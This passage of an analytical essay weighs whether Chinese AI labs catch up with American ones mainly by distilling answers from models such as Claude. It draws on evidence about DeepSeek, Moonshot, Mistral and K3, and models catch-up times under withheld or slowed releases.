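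Another test is whether companies that distilled less also trailed further behind. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had made the fewest exchanges with Claude and MiniMax the most. Yet in April McGuire considered DeepSeek's V4 probably the strongest Chinese model, though only narrowly. By September, Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, which had released the strongest Chinese model that summer. Moonshot's record is consistent with distillation being the main explanation, but DeepSeek's is evidence against it. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it covers so few companies, and each could also have distilled models from other providers.

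The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison. It could lawfully buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on the ECI, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1 from that January. Legal access to chips was evidently not enough to keep up with DeepSeek. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because Mistral was not trying to build the largest possible model with Medium 3.

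Perhaps the most revealing evidence would be a Chinese model that regularly solved problems no American model had solved, because copying American models could not fully explain that ability. K3 led in front-end coding and matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, but American models could also do these tasks. K3 was far behind on very hard mathematics and security tasks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in security. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a customer cannot easily collect good answers to train on. UK AISI and CAISI switched off those safeguards for their tests. Training for popular tests could also produce this unevenness. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech notes that Yi, an earlier Chinese model, did worse on fresh questions than on published ones. Thezvi judges that K3 is "somewhat distilled" and lags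 more in pre-training than in the later stages of training. A developer that had few chips and learned from a stronger model would likely show this pattern, but good engineers who were short of chips might produce it without distillation.

### If the leaders withhold their best models

Withholding a model makes distillation less useful. Suppose an American company releases each model six months after its staff start using it, and a Chinese developer then needs three months to buy the model's answers and train on them. Copying alone can't bring the developer within nine months of the company's best internal model. The company could still use the withheld model for its own research, and Epoch AI expects this use to widen the gap eventually, even if the difference in compute stays the same.

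Slowing the development of new models would have a different effect, because the follower might catch up. How quickly it caught up would depend on how much of its progress came from the leader. Suppose a Chinese developer is 5 months behind and normally advances at 0.8 of the leader's pace, and the leader then slows to half its usual pace.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Follower's new pace | Months until it catches up |
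|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 17 |
| Half | 0.6 | 50 |
| Three-quarters | 0.5 | Never |

The leader's new pace is 0.5 in each case, and the follower is assumed not to change its strategy. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think this question matters more for a slowdown than how many months Chinese models are behind today. A 5-month lag is weak evidence of which row of the table is closest to the truth.
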